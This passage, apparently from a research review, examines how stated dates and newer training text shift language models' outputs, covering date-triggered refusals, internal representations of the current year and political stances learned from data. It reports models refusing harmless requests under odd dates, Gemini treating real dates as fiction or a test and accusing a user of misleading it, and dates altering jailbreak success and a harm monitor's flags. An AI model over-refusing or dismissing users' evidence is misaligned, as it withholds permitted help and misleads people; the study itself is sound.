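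Schultz then wrote the same dates in words instead of digits, and the pattern over the year changed a lot. If the meaning of October had made the model more prudish, "October" should have had the same effect as "10". He concluded that most of the ups and downs probably came from the tokens, although he thought a dip in late February might be about the date itself. The evidence for that dip is weak because he smoothed the graph with a 15-day moving average, which produces convincing waves even from random numbers. In another experiment, the model played a salesman and offered larger discounts in the middle of the month. That pattern appeared with both digits and words, so the meaning of the date may have played a part, but Schultz reports no statistical test.

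Later results show how easily someone could misread a seasonal effect. Zahran and colleagues found that dates in January changed Llama-3.2-3B's output five times as much as the median date did, and dates in December twice as much. The template's cutoff line names December 2023, so dates close to it may have a special effect. The researchers also measured every change against a date in July, and January is the month furthest from July, so the larger changes may reflect that distance. They could not separate these two explanations, neither of which involves winter holidays.

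### Old dates make some models refuse

Zahran and colleagues also looked for the dates that reduce performance most. They used an algorithm to search about 3.7 million combinations of day, month and year, from the year 0000 to 9999, for those that changed a model's output most. The combinations included impossible dates such as 31 February. The researchers then tested the worst dates on new questions. Accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount only in the two Llama models. Llama-3.2-3B lost up to 20.8 points with a date in 1963, and Llama-3.1-8B lost up to 36.5 points with 17 January 3846.

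Much of this loss came from models refusing to answer harmless test questions. To see whether the date also affects refusals of sensitive requests, the researchers tested all six models on part of XSTest: 100 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones (such as how to kill a computer process) and 100 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of harmless requests that each model refused.

| Model | Dates in 2024–2026 | 28 September 1963 | 25 February 1941 |
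|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6–9 | 18 | 22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9–10 | 31 | 24 |
| Mistral-24B | 10–12 | 22 | 24 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 17–20 | 19 | 17 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 8–12 | 12 | 10 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0–3 | 0 | 2 |

Recent dates made no significant difference to any model. The old dates raised refusals in the first three models and had little effect on the others. For Mistral, only the 1941 increase is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The search selected the two old dates because they lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy, so they are not typical of their decades. Four randomly chosen dates outside 2024–2026 raised that model's refusals from 6% to only 9–12%.

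The table's apparent shift in disposition under old dates doesn't go in the direction that era selection would predict. Developers teach chatbots to refuse requests that sound dangerous, and writers in 1941 could not have supplied examples of this habit. Two dates in the far future also made Llama-3.1-8B refuse more, up to 28% of harmless requests, although no text exists from those years. The model seems to react to an odd date, whether past or future.

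Harmful requests are a better test of era selection, since some things that a modern assistant refuses to help with were once acceptable. On the main measure, a classifier that labels refusals, no date significantly changed how often any model refused harmful requests. A second measure, which searches replies for stock refusal phrases, showed Mistral refusing 73% of them at the 1941 and 1963 dates, instead of 83%. This is the only sign of an assistant becoming more permissive under an old date, and it is weak. The classifier matched human judgments more often than the phrase search did (92% against 88% on an earlier set of replies), and the phrase search can miss refusals in unusual words. Reading Mistral's replies would show whether it actually helped with more of the requests.

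Some refusals included a reason. In one, Llama-3.2-3B wrote that its knowledge "stopped in 1963", and another reply described 1 July 1963 as an invalid date because it was before the birth of the computer. These replies suggest a conflict between the date and the cutoff line, since a model can't have learned from text written decades after the current date. But most refusals were generic, and only six of the 25 that the researchers checked by hand mentioned the date, the year or the cutoff.

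The researchers tested this explanation by editing the cutoff line in Llama-3.2-3B's template. With the most damaging dates, the model lost 18.8 points on MMLU and 20.8 points on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions such as "use no commas".

| Cutoff line | Loss on MMLU | Loss on IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 (original) | 18.8 | 20.8 |
| Moved to 1900 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| Deleted | 7.3 | 3.1 |
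| Moved to 3000 | 7.3 | 12.5 |

Moving the cutoff to 1900 removed the contradiction and nearly all the accuracy loss. But moving it to 3000 made the contradiction worse and still reduced the loss, so the order of the two dates can't be the whole explanation. The other four models' templates also contain a cutoff line, and none of those models lost benchmark accuracy through refusals.

The exact date mattered too. Llama-3.1-8B lost 36.5 points when the prompt was dated 17 January 3846 but gained one point when it was dated 14 July of the same year. Llama-3.2-3B showed more of a pattern across years. With the day fixed at 14 July, its IFEval score was 5 to 21 points lower for years between 1800 and 1990 and recovered by 2000. So a small model can change how often it follows instructions or refuses across a whole historical period without adopting any of the period's views.

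Changing the date also changed which stored jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) still worked on Llama models. It also affected how often a monitor that reads a model's internal activity flagged a request as harmful.

### Nobody seems to have varied the year on moral questions

No published experiment appears to have asked a model moral or political questions under many different stated years and recorded the model's own stance. The closest studies change something in the prompt other than the date.

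*Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested whether the wording of a political question affects a model's answer. Opposing sides often use different terms for the same policy, such as "estate tax" and "death tax". The choice of term consistently shifted models' stances, and for some models and answer formats it reversed which side they supported. When a question contained a political assumption, all seven models in the main analysis moved toward that assumption in both multiple-choice and free-text answers.

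*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) ran a similar test with moral dilemmas in which one option breaks a rule. Without added context, 19 of 22 models were more likely to follow the rule than break it. Most models moved towards breaking it when the paper varied the consequences, the emotional content or the relationships between the people involved.

These results show that a model's stance can still move after post-training, and in a predictable direction, unlike the test scores that went up and down at random with the date. But loaded terms and details about consequences give the model a side to take or a reason to change its answer, and the line "Today is 14 March 1950" does neither. If the year changed a model's answer on wives and work, the effect would have to come from learned associations, and nobody has measured how strong those are.

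Economists have changed the date in questions that call for a judgement, though not a moral one. In *Fake Date Tests*, a Bank of Russia working paper, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) tested whether a model's forecasts for past years are real forecasts or memories of what happened. In one prompt, they set the date to 15 May 2005, gave the latest US interest rate, growth and inflation figures, and asked for the interest rate a year later. They also told the model to use no other knowledge from after May 2002. In their first test, they kept the figures and the instruction but moved the current date to well after the model's release. A model that followed the instruction should produce the same spread of forecasts for both dates.

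None of the models they tested passed, which they interpret as a sign that models use their knowledge of the real period even when told not to. In one reply for 2005, the model used the Federal Reserve's behaviour in the 1990s to predict that rates would probably rise by about two points within a year. Rates did rise from 3% to 5% by May 2006, but the reply alone doesn't show whether the model inferred this or recalled it from its training data.

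This is the best evidence so far that a stated date can make a model use what it has learned about a period, even against instructions. But the evidence concerns facts, and people often write interest rates down next to their dates. The same method would work for norms, with the woman's job offer in place of the interest rate.

### A test that can tell norms from noise

Separating era selection from date noise takes many years, a prediction for each of them, and some dates for which era selection predicts nothing.

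The predictions can come from opinion polls. For each question and date, the model's answer has four parts:

answer = present-day answer + β × (opinion in that year − opinion today) + quirk of the date + sampling error

Here *β* (beta) is the share of the historical change in opinion that the model follows. Suppose 20% of people approved of something in 1936 and 80% approve now, and a model approves in 84% of its replies under 1936 dates and 90% under today's date. Public approval changed by 60 points and the model's by 6, so β is 0.1. Era selection predicts that β is above zero. Date noise, reported history and a fixed outlook all predict a β near zero, and date noise also predicts large quirks.

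β will probably be small, since naming a year often failed to help even with the survey questions in *ChronoCulture*. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* also found that a year in the system prompt changes the year a model gives when asked, but hardly affects the verb tenses it associates with different years.

Detecting a small effect takes many dates, and extra replies can't replace them. Suppose the quirk of a date typically moves a model's approval by 5 points in either direction. Two single dates will then typically differ by about 7 points by chance, enough to hide the 6-point effect of 1936. Asking 100,000 times doesn't help, because a date's quirk is the same in every reply. The earlier estimate of 8,500 replies per condition covered only sampling error. With 30 dates from each period, the chance difference between the two averages falls to about 1.3 points,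 and the 6-point effect is easy to see.

The 30 dates should span several years, preferably 1931 to 1940 with some written in words, because thirty days in 1936 would share any quirk of "1936". The part of the date that matters depends on the model. Within 2024–2026, the month explained about half of the variation in how strongly a date changed the Llama models' output, while for Mistral the year explained 83–95% of it.

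The test needs both topics on which people used to be stricter, such as married women's work, and topics on which they used to be more lenient, such as smoking in offices. A model that only becomes sterner under old dates would have a positive β on the first kind and a negative β on the second. Topics on which opinion reversed are also useful, as countries with reversals were in the survey studies. American support for the death penalty, for example, fell to 42% in Gallup's polls in 1966 and rose to 80% by 1994. Researchers can also shuffle the polls' years at random many times, recompute β each time, and check whether the correct order fits better, as Daryani and colleagues did with countries.

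Nonsense dates provide the controls:

- A year such as 3846 has no writers, so if the model becomes stricter there as well as in 1941, it is reacting to the strangeness of the date.
- An impossible day in a real year, such as 31 February 1936, should still bring out the norms of 1936 under era selection, since the year is perfectly clear.
- A line such as "Room 1936" contains the same number without making it a date, and should have no effect on norms.

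Researchers should count refusals separately, because if a model refuses a quarter of the questions under an old date, its average stance may change only because the set of answered questions has changed. They could delete the template's cutoff line to reduce refusals, or test the model with and without it. Open models suit this experiment better because researchers can read the whole prompt and check that it contains only one date.

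All of this would take little compute. Asking forty questions on six dates in each of fifty years takes 12,000 prompts. For questions with fixed options, the researcher can skip sampling replies and read the probability of each option from a single pass through the model, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did with exam questions. Requests for advice take more compute, since each needs a full reply and a judge to decide what it recommends.

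If the prompt used period prose instead of a date, the test would need another control, because a model may simply agree with the writer. One solution is to pair letters from 1913 by writers who disagree, such as a suffragist and an opponent of votes for women. If the model agrees with whichever writer it is given, it is following the writer's opinion. If both letters move it towards the majority view of that year, the period is more likely to be the cause.

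## How models represent the current year

The experiments that change a date line assume that "Today is 14 March 1950" can change what year a model takes it to be. A person who believes it is 2023 names that year when asked, uses the past tense for 2019 and the future tense for 2027, and assumes that a newspaper dated 2026 is a joke. A language model can show the same signs, and if it shows all of them, it is reasonable to say that it "believes" it is 2023, without claiming that it has an inner calendar. But in models the signs are often inconsistent, and a prompt can change one of them without changing the rest.

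### The year implied by verb tense

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, by a team at Stanford, measures two of these signs separately. For the first measurement, the researchers gave a model the words "In 1960 there" and read off the probabilities of the next word. "Was" and "were" imply that 1960 is over, while "is", "are" and "will" imply that it is not. They repeated this for every year from 1950 to 2050 and looked for the first year in which the present and future forms together were likelier than the past ones. This is the model's *verb-tense year*. (They counted the present with the future because English often uses one for the other, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled".)

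For 13 base models, the verb-tense year missed the training cutoff by 0.85 years on average. It was right for four of them, one or two years early for eight and a year late for one. The early errors make sense because people keep writing about a year long after it ends, so at the cutoff most of the past-tense text about the last year or two has not been written yet. An older method, which looks for the month whose version of a text the model predicts best, missed by 2.71 years. The shift from past to present also appeared with other sentences, including ones in which the verb comes before the year, such as "The mood was celebratory in 2019".

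The researchers traced the source of the verb-tense year in OLMo2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data is public. OLMo2 was pretrained first on a large body of web text and then on a smaller, curated mixture. The researchers counted how often "In [year] there" came before each verb form in samples of the two datasets. The counts alone implied that the current year was 2020 in the first stage and 2024 in the second. Between the stages, the verb-tense year moved from 2021 to 2023 in the 1-billion-parameter model and from 2022 to 2024 in the 7-billion-parameter model. It hardly changed within a stage, and post-training did not change it. The verb-tense year therefore seems to reflect little more than how the training text used verbs.

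### The year a model names when asked

The second measurement is the *declared year*, the average year in a model's replies when prompted for the current year. The researchers gave base models ten openings to complete, such as "Today, the year is", and gave assistants ten matching requests.

OLMo2's base models did not consistently name the same current year. The smaller model's answers averaged 2011 but varied across different openings with a standard deviation of 15 years, and it gave the year it chose a probability of only about 6%. After supervised fine-tuning on dialogues, the same model answered 2023 every time and gave that year a probability of about 60%.

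Fine-tuning could have had this effect by teaching the model to answer questions or by showing it many mentions of 2023. To test these explanations, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with altered data. When they deleted every example containing a number of 1000 or more, about a quarter of the data, the model still favored one year, but that year was 2021 and its probability was only 19%. When they instead added a fixed number to every year in the data, the year the model gave shifted by the same amount, even when that number was 200. Learning to answer questions therefore makes the model's answer consistent, and the years in the dialogues largely determine which year it gives.

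An assistant that correctly names its cutoff year learned to do so from a small set of dialogues late in training, while its habit of writing "In 2019 there was" comes from all of pretraining.

### A single direction for past and future

The researchers also looked for where OLMo2-7B stores the link between a year and its tense. For each token in a text, a model keeps a long list of numbers, which every layer of the network reads and adds to. A *direction* (or one-dimensional subspace) is one weighted sum of those numbers. If some direction carries the information that a year is in the past, changing the value of that sum should change the verb, even if everything else in the list stays the same.

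Testing a direction takes three steps:

1. Run the model on "In 1960, there", which it would normally continue with a past-tense verb.
2. Run it on "In 2040, there" and record the value along the direction.
3. Run the 1960 sentence again with the recorded value in place of its own, and check whether the model now predicts a present or future verb.

An algorithm searched for the direction that made such swaps work most often. It learned from 20,480 pairs of sentences with years between 1000 and 4000, and the researchers scored the result on 1,024 further pairs. They found a working direction in layers 4 to 22 of the network's 32, on the last token of the year. (OLMo2 splits "2002" into "200" and "2", so this is the final digit.)

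A powerful search can find a direction that works by accident, so the result needs controls. A randomly chosen direction scored 14%, which is what a useless one would score, because both years called for the same tense in 14% of the test pairs. The search found no working direction in a network with random weights. Copying a value from "In Amsterdam there", which names no year, mostly failed to change the tense.

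In one control, the researchers copied the value from a sum such as "999 - 1 + 1789 is", and the swap unexpectedly worked more than 90% of the time in several early layers, though not in late ones. Early layers therefore represent 1789 like a past year even in arithmetic, and only later layers distinguish it from a date. This complicates the "Room 1936" control suggested for experiments on norms, because if a room number slightly changed a model's moral answers, the cause could be that early layers represent 1936 as a year.

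The direction encodes a property of whichever year is in the sentence, not the current year itself, much as another part of the network might encode that Lyon is in France. The researchers compare the process to recalling facts. On this account, the model produces "was" for 1960 by looking up "past" as an attribute of that year, not by comparing it with a stored current year. The current year is only the point where the attribute changes. If that is right, there is no obvious way for a sentence announcing a new date to affect the lookup.

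The researchers found no comparable mechanism for the declared year. They switched off small parts of the network in turn and measured how much the answer changed. The parts that mattered differed between the prompts "What is the current year?" and "Current year:", and were often at the first word of the prompt, even when that word was unrelated to time.

### Attempts to change the year

The researchers tested whether one method could move both years, using versions of OLMo2-1B and target years from 1900 to 2250. The table gives the results for the target year 1988.

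| Method | Declared year | Verb-tense year |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt: "The current year is 1988" | 1988 | 2022 |
| Fine-tuning on dialogues with every year moved back by 35 | 1988 | 2020 |
| Weight edit to the model's answer about the current year | 1988 | 2023 |
| Weight edit to the links between years and tenses | 2023 | 1988 |

The system prompt is the method closest to an ordinary date line. The version of the model in the table was fine-tuned with "The current year is 2023" in its system prompt, and it declared the target year for 94.6% of the 351 targets. A version without this fine-tuning did so for 50.7%, so a model partly has to learn to use such a line. The verb-tense year matched the target in only 1.7% and 1.4% of cases, and it stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever year the prompt gave.

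Fine-tuning on shifted years moved the verb-tense year further, but only toward the future. Of eight models, each trained with a different shift, only the one with a target of 2029 matched it exactly. The models with targets of 2041 and 2058 reached 2040 and 2050. All four models with a target in the past (1988, 2005, 2008 and 2017) ended up at 2020. Pretraining data contains a great deal of past-tense text about 1988 and little text about 2041, which is probably why the year was so much harder to shift into the past.

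A *weight edit* directly changes selected numbers in the network, without further ordinary training. An edit aimed at the statement "The current year is" made the model declare the target year for all eight targets, but its verb tenses still implied a year in the early 2020s. An edit aimed at sentences such as "In 1988 she" brought the verb-tense year within six years of every target, including 2223, but the model still declared the year to be 2022 or 2023. The two years are separate enough inside the model that changing one does not change the other.

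These figures come from a model with 1 billion parameters. The researchers also tried the system prompt, without retraining, on nine models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 families, and the results varied a lot. Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B both declared every target year correctly, but their verb-tense year matched the target 1.1% and 53.3% of the time, respectively. Size alone doesn't explain the variation, because Gemma's 4-billion-parameter model did better on verbs (39.9%) than its 27-billion-parameter one (25.6%).

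*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* treats all of these results as failures, which seems too strong for Qwen3.5-27B. The test counts only exact matches, so a model that is told it is 1988 and shifts its verbs to 1990 would count as a miss. Nearly two thirds of the target years are also after 2023, and there is almost no text from those years to draw on. The prompt moves the tense of every sentence to exactly the right year more than half the time, which is a real effect. Nobody has run the test on the much larger models that most people use.

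### Events instead of dates

A prompt can also imply a date by describing an event. The researchers tested this with 29 phrases that name an event without its year, such as "During the Edward Snowden NSA surveillance revelations, there" (2013) and "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there" (2026). If a model inferred each event's date, its completions should shift from the past tense to the present and future for events after its training cutoff, as they do when the prompt gives only a year.

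In the four OLMo2 models tested, the past tense was more likely throughout, even for events that had not yet happened when training ended. This tendency was stronger in the fine-tuned versions than in the base ones.

Of these tests, this one comes closest to using an implied state of the world, but it is small. Only seven of the 29 events fall after 2023, so only those could have produced the change. One of them, the presidential campaign "won by Trump" in 2024, has the same wording as the prompt for 2016, so no model could date it. People also tend to use phrases that begin "During the" and name an event when looking back, which favours "was" whatever the date. The result suggests that a well-known event is a weaker signal of time than a four-digit year, at least for choosing a verb. It does not show how a model would respond to a fuller description, such as a household with a ration book,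 a coal fire and no telephone.

### The year of a model's facts

The facts a model gives can also imply a year. If a model says PyeongChang hosted the latest Winter Olympics, its answer implies a year between 2018 and 2021. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues found that Llama 2's answers implied a year around 2019. They used about 20,000 questions built from Wikipedia tables, and each question had at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023.

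Llama 2 had already stored many of the newer answers before it was fine-tuned to answer for 2022. The fine-tuning used only 5,000 questions, and putting the year and a few examples in the prompt improved its answers almost as much. When the researchers accepted an answer from any year, the score barely changed, from 55.9 out of 100 before the fine-tuning to 55.4 after it, so the training mostly changed which of several stored answers the model gave. Learning the question format was not enough to cause this shift, because training on the same kind of questions with answers from random years did not move the model's answers to the present.

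This is good evidence that a model can store knowledge from several years at once and that later training can select among them. Selection worked best for years with plenty of text. Llama 2 was easier to align to 2019 than to any other year tested. It did worse when aligned to 2022 or 2023, probably because the web still had relatively little text about recent events when its training data was collected.

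A later test by the Stanford team casts doubt on the idea of a single "year of the facts". The team asked OLMo2 models about 18 recurring events and offices, such as Nobel prizes and the German chancellor, phrasing each question three ways. The base models gave the answer that was current at the cutoff 4% of the time, a real but older answer 81% of the time, and an invented one the rest of the time. Their answers pointed to different years for different facts. The fine-tuned models gave more recent answers but declined 54% of the questions. An average year of 2019 may therefore combine facts scattered over a decade.

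Factual answers and verb use also responded differently to retraining. Zhao and colleagues moved Llama 2's answers back to 2010 with examples that never mentioned the year. The Stanford team could not move verb use back even to 2017 by changing the years in the dialogues. The two studies used different models, but their training data also differed. Zhao and colleagues trained on answers that were true in 2010, while the Stanford team changed the years in modern dialogues and left the rest of the content modern.

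### Assistants that dispute the date

Users have noticed the gap between these signs in ordinary conversations, especially with Google's Gemini models. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), a thread on Google's developer forum, a user noticed that the model's reasoning described dates in 2025 as far in the future and blamed the clock on the user's computer. The user then told the model that it was 3 April 2025. In its reasoning, the model considered a typo (which it judged most likely), a sincere mistake, a test and a wrong clock, but not that its own idea of the year might be out of date. It replied that its internal clock gave the date as 3 April 2024, though it has no such clock.

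Another user in the thread shared a picture from a security camera and kept arguing about its date. The model eventually agreed that the user was sending it information from 2025, but it still placed itself in April 2024.

*Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues* (2025) is the report that comes closest to the laboratory result. While giving feedback on a document, the model correctly described "now" as 3 April 2025. It still objected to citations dated January and March 2025 because they seemed to come from the future, and it advised the writer to describe events from those months as possibilities. One conversation proves little, but this is what we would expect if a model's declared year differed from the year implied by its verb tenses.

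Gemini 3 behaved similarly. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* (2025) reports that when Gemini 3 Pro was asked to edit a nonfiction newsletter about AI, its reasoning treated the newsletter as fiction and the date in its system prompt, 18 November 2025, as the future. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion About the Year* (2025) reports that the day before its release, Gemini 3 rejected AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's attempts to prove that it was 2025 and suggested that he was trying to mislead it.

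Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 stopped disputing the date and apologised once it could search the web. Users of the older model noticed that the Gemini web app gave the correct date while AI Studio, Google's site for developers, did not. One explained that the app's models have search and other tools by default and AI Studio's do not.

Even with search results, a model can still reason as if the current date were hypothetical. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026) describes questions put to Gemini 3 Pro in February 2026, with the date in the prompt and search results available. When asked who led the Department of War, the model gave the correct name, but its reasoning had described the news stories behind the answer as alternate reality or satire. On another question, it treated the explicit date in the prompt as further evidence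 of a test. It nearly always reached a reasonable answer, but only after considering at length the idea that the present was hypothetical.

Models may dispute dates after their training cutoff because a prompt set in those years resembles fiction. Everything they read about that period was forecast, planning or fiction. But every model has a cutoff, and users report this behaviour mostly for Gemini, so post-training probably matters as well. Researchers at Google DeepMind (2026) tested the role of post-training in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* They fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, a successor of OLMo2, then gave it 800 prompts that ask for summaries of documents dated 2026. The fine-tuned model disputed dates when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the training responses, but not when the responses came from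 Olmo's own data.

Gemini's answers to the small share of prompts that mentioned dates were enough on their own to produce the date confusion, and replacing only those answers with Olmo's removed it. Yet deleting those prompts had almost no effect on the confusion. The team suggests that the other answers are enough to teach it because it fits the rest of Gemini's manner. A reader's quick comparison found date confusion in a Qwen model nearly as often as in Google's Gemma models, although the team describes it as something other models lack.

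There is a real risk that a model will treat a 1950 date as a cue to pretend, since Gemini did much the same with dates only a year or so ahead of its training data. Reasoning traces, where a developer shows them, can help detect this, as can refusals in which the model calls the date impossible, like the one Zahran and colleagues recorded under a 1963 date.

### From verb tense to norms

No experiment on the year implied by a model's verb tenses measured norms, so any conclusion about norms rests on analogy. A model learns which tense goes with 1988 from a vast number of sentences, and it presumably learns which opinions go with 1950 in much the same way. When a sentence names the year, the model retrieves what goes with that year. A date at the top of the prompt is harder to use because it has to change how the model writes about everything else, and for tense it mostly failed to do so.

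If norms behave like tense, "In 1950, most people thought that a wife" should bring out the opinions that the model associates with 1950, while "Today is 14 March 1950" above a request for advice should do very little. The same pattern would appear if the model were only reporting history. Prompts can easily change the year a model declares, but this is weak evidence that a date line would also change its norms. The model can simply repeat a year given in the prompt, but a date line contains no opinion about married women's work for it to repeat.

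The analogy could fail in several ways. The evidence that 1988 is in the past is overwhelming, but people disagree about moral questions in every period, so a cue too weak to change a model's verb tense might still change its moral opinions. Post-training also left the verb-tense year unchanged, and developers have no particular reason to change it, but they deliberately train models on how to handle moral questions. That training could make a model's moral stances harder to change than its verb tense, or as easy to change as its declared year. If Qwen3.5-27B is a better guide to large assistants than OLMo2-1B, a date line may affect more of a model's writing than most of these results suggest.

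The same methods could test norms directly. Researchers could ask the edited OLMo2-1B whose verb-tense year is 1988 the opinion questions that Yakura and colleagues put to talkie. Since the edit changes only the links between years and tenses, the model's opinions would probably stay the same, and any change would mean that it stores opinions and those links together. More ambitiously, researchers could search OLMo2-7B for a direction on the year token that switches the ending of "In 1950, most people thought that a wife" from disapproval to approval. They could then check whether that direction affects the model's advice when the year appears only in the system prompt.

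## What training on newer text does to a model's values

Developers who want a model to know about last year's events often use *continued pretraining*, which resumes next-token training on text from after the model's cutoff. Their aim is to add facts, so any change in values would be a side effect.

### Three routes from new text to a new answer

Suppose a woman in Lyon asks a French model whose training text ends in 1964 whether to take a job her husband opposes, and it advises her to get his agreement first. After its developers continue its pretraining on text from 1966, it advises her to take the job. At least three things could explain the change.

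The 1966 text may contain new opinions. If columnists now treat a wife's job as her own decision, a model that learns to continue their columns may start to answer as they would.

The newer text may instead contain *new facts*. Because the law changed in 1965, her husband can no longer legally oppose her taking the job, so the same values would now lead to different advice.

Alternatively, the training may change which year the model treats as the present. Suppose its earlier training data included magazine articles from the 1950s predicting that it would be normal for wives to work in the later 1960s. If the model now treats 1966 as the present, those predictions describe the present, and they could affect its answer even if the new text never mentions wives.

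Developers want new facts to change a model's advice. The other two routes would change the model's own stance, and we can't tell from the two answers alone which route caused the difference. One check is to tell the 1964 model about the new law in the prompt. If it then gives the 1966 advice, new facts are enough to explain the difference. The cleanest way to test the effect of a new present would be to change only the year the model takes to be current, as the Stanford team did with weight edits, and then ask for its opinions.

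### What six refreshed models learned and forgot

In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) updated six open base models as a developer would, by continuing their pretraining on web pages crawled after each model's cutoff. The models came from the OLMo2, Llama and Gemma families and had 1 to 8 billion parameters. Most runs used 6 billion tokens, compared with the roughly 4.2 trillion used to pretrain OLMo2. The researchers then tested the models on questions generated from daily news, about events before and after the cutoff.

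On a combined score from 0 to 1, five of the six models improved on events after the cutoff, by 0.043 on average across all six. Five also improved on older events, by an average of 0.027. Only 30–40% of the page addresses in the new crawls had never appeared in an earlier crawl, so the models were partly training on old material again. This may help explain why most of them improved on older events instead of forgetting them.

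Many answers changed in both directions, which the averages don't show. For true-or-false questions, the table gives the share of all questions on which a model went from wrong to right (gained) or from right to wrong (lost).

| Model | Older events: gained | Older events: lost | Newer events: gained | Newer events: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 26.0% | 9.3% | 25.3% | 13.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 20.7% | 13.1% | 20.6% | 15.6% |
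| OLMo2-1B | 20.0% | 12.3% | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.3% | 10.4% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% | 8.5% | 16.0% | 14.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.7% | 10.2% | 10.7% | 11.8% |

Across 191 combinations of model, settings and data, models that gained more answers also lost more. The best-fitting line implies about 0.6 answers lost for each additional answer gained, plus a small constant, so a model that gained answers to 20% of the questions would typically lose answers to about 14.5%. The researchers suggest that this happens because a network stores facts in overlapping patterns of weights, so storing a new fact disturbs others.

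OLMo2-7B switched between right and wrong on more than a third of the questions about older events, even though nothing about those events had changed. Answers to yes-or-no moral questions could flip in the same way. A comparison of a model's moral answers before and after training on newer text would therefore show changes even if that text contained no opinions. Interpreting those changes would require knowing how many answers flip after the same amount of training on old text.

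Öncel and colleagues tested models on news questions and thirteen standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and common sense, but didn't measure values or safety. Every model's average benchmark score stayed within 0.01 of its starting point, and the largest loss on any one benchmark was 0.06, on a test of common sense. These stable scores are weak evidence of stable values, since a model's answers about the death penalty could change without affecting its arithmetic.

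Values could move more or less than these scores did. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that next-token training alone gives a model separate internal directions for five kinds of moral language, and that post-training reorganizes this structure instead of creating it. Continued pretraining is the same kind of training, so it could presumably alter the structure too. But the pages in this experiment came from a collection filtered for educational content. A page that explains photosynthesis contains few opinions, and the filter probably removed much of the argument that newer news and forum posts would include.

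Changes made at this stage can also survive post-training. After identical post-training, the refreshed versions of OLMo2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B still did better than the originals on the news questions. The final step, direct preference optimisation, increased the advantage for OLMo2-7B and slightly reduced it for Llama. A shift in opinion may not survive as well, because post-training deals with opinions much more directly than with recent news.

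### How far opinionated text moves a model

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) ran the classic experiment on opinions in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They continued the pretraining of two models that were already old, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of text, one for each combination of political leaning (left, center or right) and source (news outlets or the discussion site Reddit). Before and after this training, they measured each model's response to the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a popular questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social axis, each running from −10 to 10. One statement is "Mothers may have careers, but their first duty is to be homemakers".

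RoBERTa fills in blanks, so the researchers gave it a sentence of the form "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "disagree". GPT-2 generated a reply, and another model classified whether the reply agreed with the statement.

The models generally shifted toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on. In the largest reported shift, left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03. But the researchers call most of the shifts "relatively small". RoBERTa's social score moved by an average of 1.60 points (8% of the scale) after training on Reddit and 0.64 points (3%) after training on news. More text and more passes over it did not push the model to either extreme.

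These collections were one-sided by design, unlike the text in an ordinary refresh. If a year of new text includes both sides of an argument, their effects should partly cancel, and a model's stance should move only where the balance between them has changed. I would expect an ordinary year of text to have a smaller effect than 1.60 points, though an experiment with RoBERTa can't establish its size.

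Feng and colleagues also split each collection of text at 20 January 2017, when Donald Trump took office, and trained separate copies of the models on the earlier and later parts. In most cases, the copy trained on the later text ended up further from the political centre. The researchers take this as a sign that the models picked up growing polarisation in American public life. Both copies started from the same weights and were trained on the same kind of source, so the date of the text is a more likely explanation here than in most comparisons. But the later text differs in its events and topics as well as its opinions, so the comparison can't separate the effect of new opinions from that of new facts.

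They also noticed that BERT and its relatives were more socially conservative than the GPT models, and suggested this might be because their training text included older books, while web text tends to be more liberal. If so, the age of the text affected the models' stance, but the two families differ in many other ways, and the study did not test the idea.

More recent evidence comes from models whose training data is public. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, studied OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They sampled hundreds of thousands of training documents and had a language model label which ones supported or opposed each of eight broad policies, such as a larger welfare state or stricter migration rules. For each policy they calculated

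data stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

If 300 documents support a policy and 100 oppose it, the data stance is 0.5. The models' own stances came from their answers to 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries. Each statement had 72 versions, with 30 answers sampled per version.

The two kinds of stance were correlated across the eight policies, at 0.88 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. For OLMo 3 and its main pretraining data, the correlation was 0.92 for the base version and 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning, so most of it was present before post-training. For Pythia, it was 0.66 and not statistically significant, partly because that model gave many invalid answers.

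The researchers acknowledge that the link is an association and does not show that changing the data would change the model. I think their figures weaken the evidence further. The average correlation among the four pretraining collections was 0.96, so OLMo 3's answers would probably match Falcon's training data nearly as well as its own. The link therefore can't show whether a model follows its particular training text or what nearly all English web text has in common.

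The three models came out in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and the balance of opinion in their training data leaned the same way on all eight policies. On foreign policy and economic policy, though, the strength of that lean differed by roughly a factor of two between the two older models' data and OLMo 3's. The researchers attribute this to how carefully each collection was filtered, but the dates of the text could also have contributed. Refreshing a model with another year or two of crawled text would probably not reverse its position on the welfare state, though it might well strengthen or weaken it.

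### When the newer text is about AI

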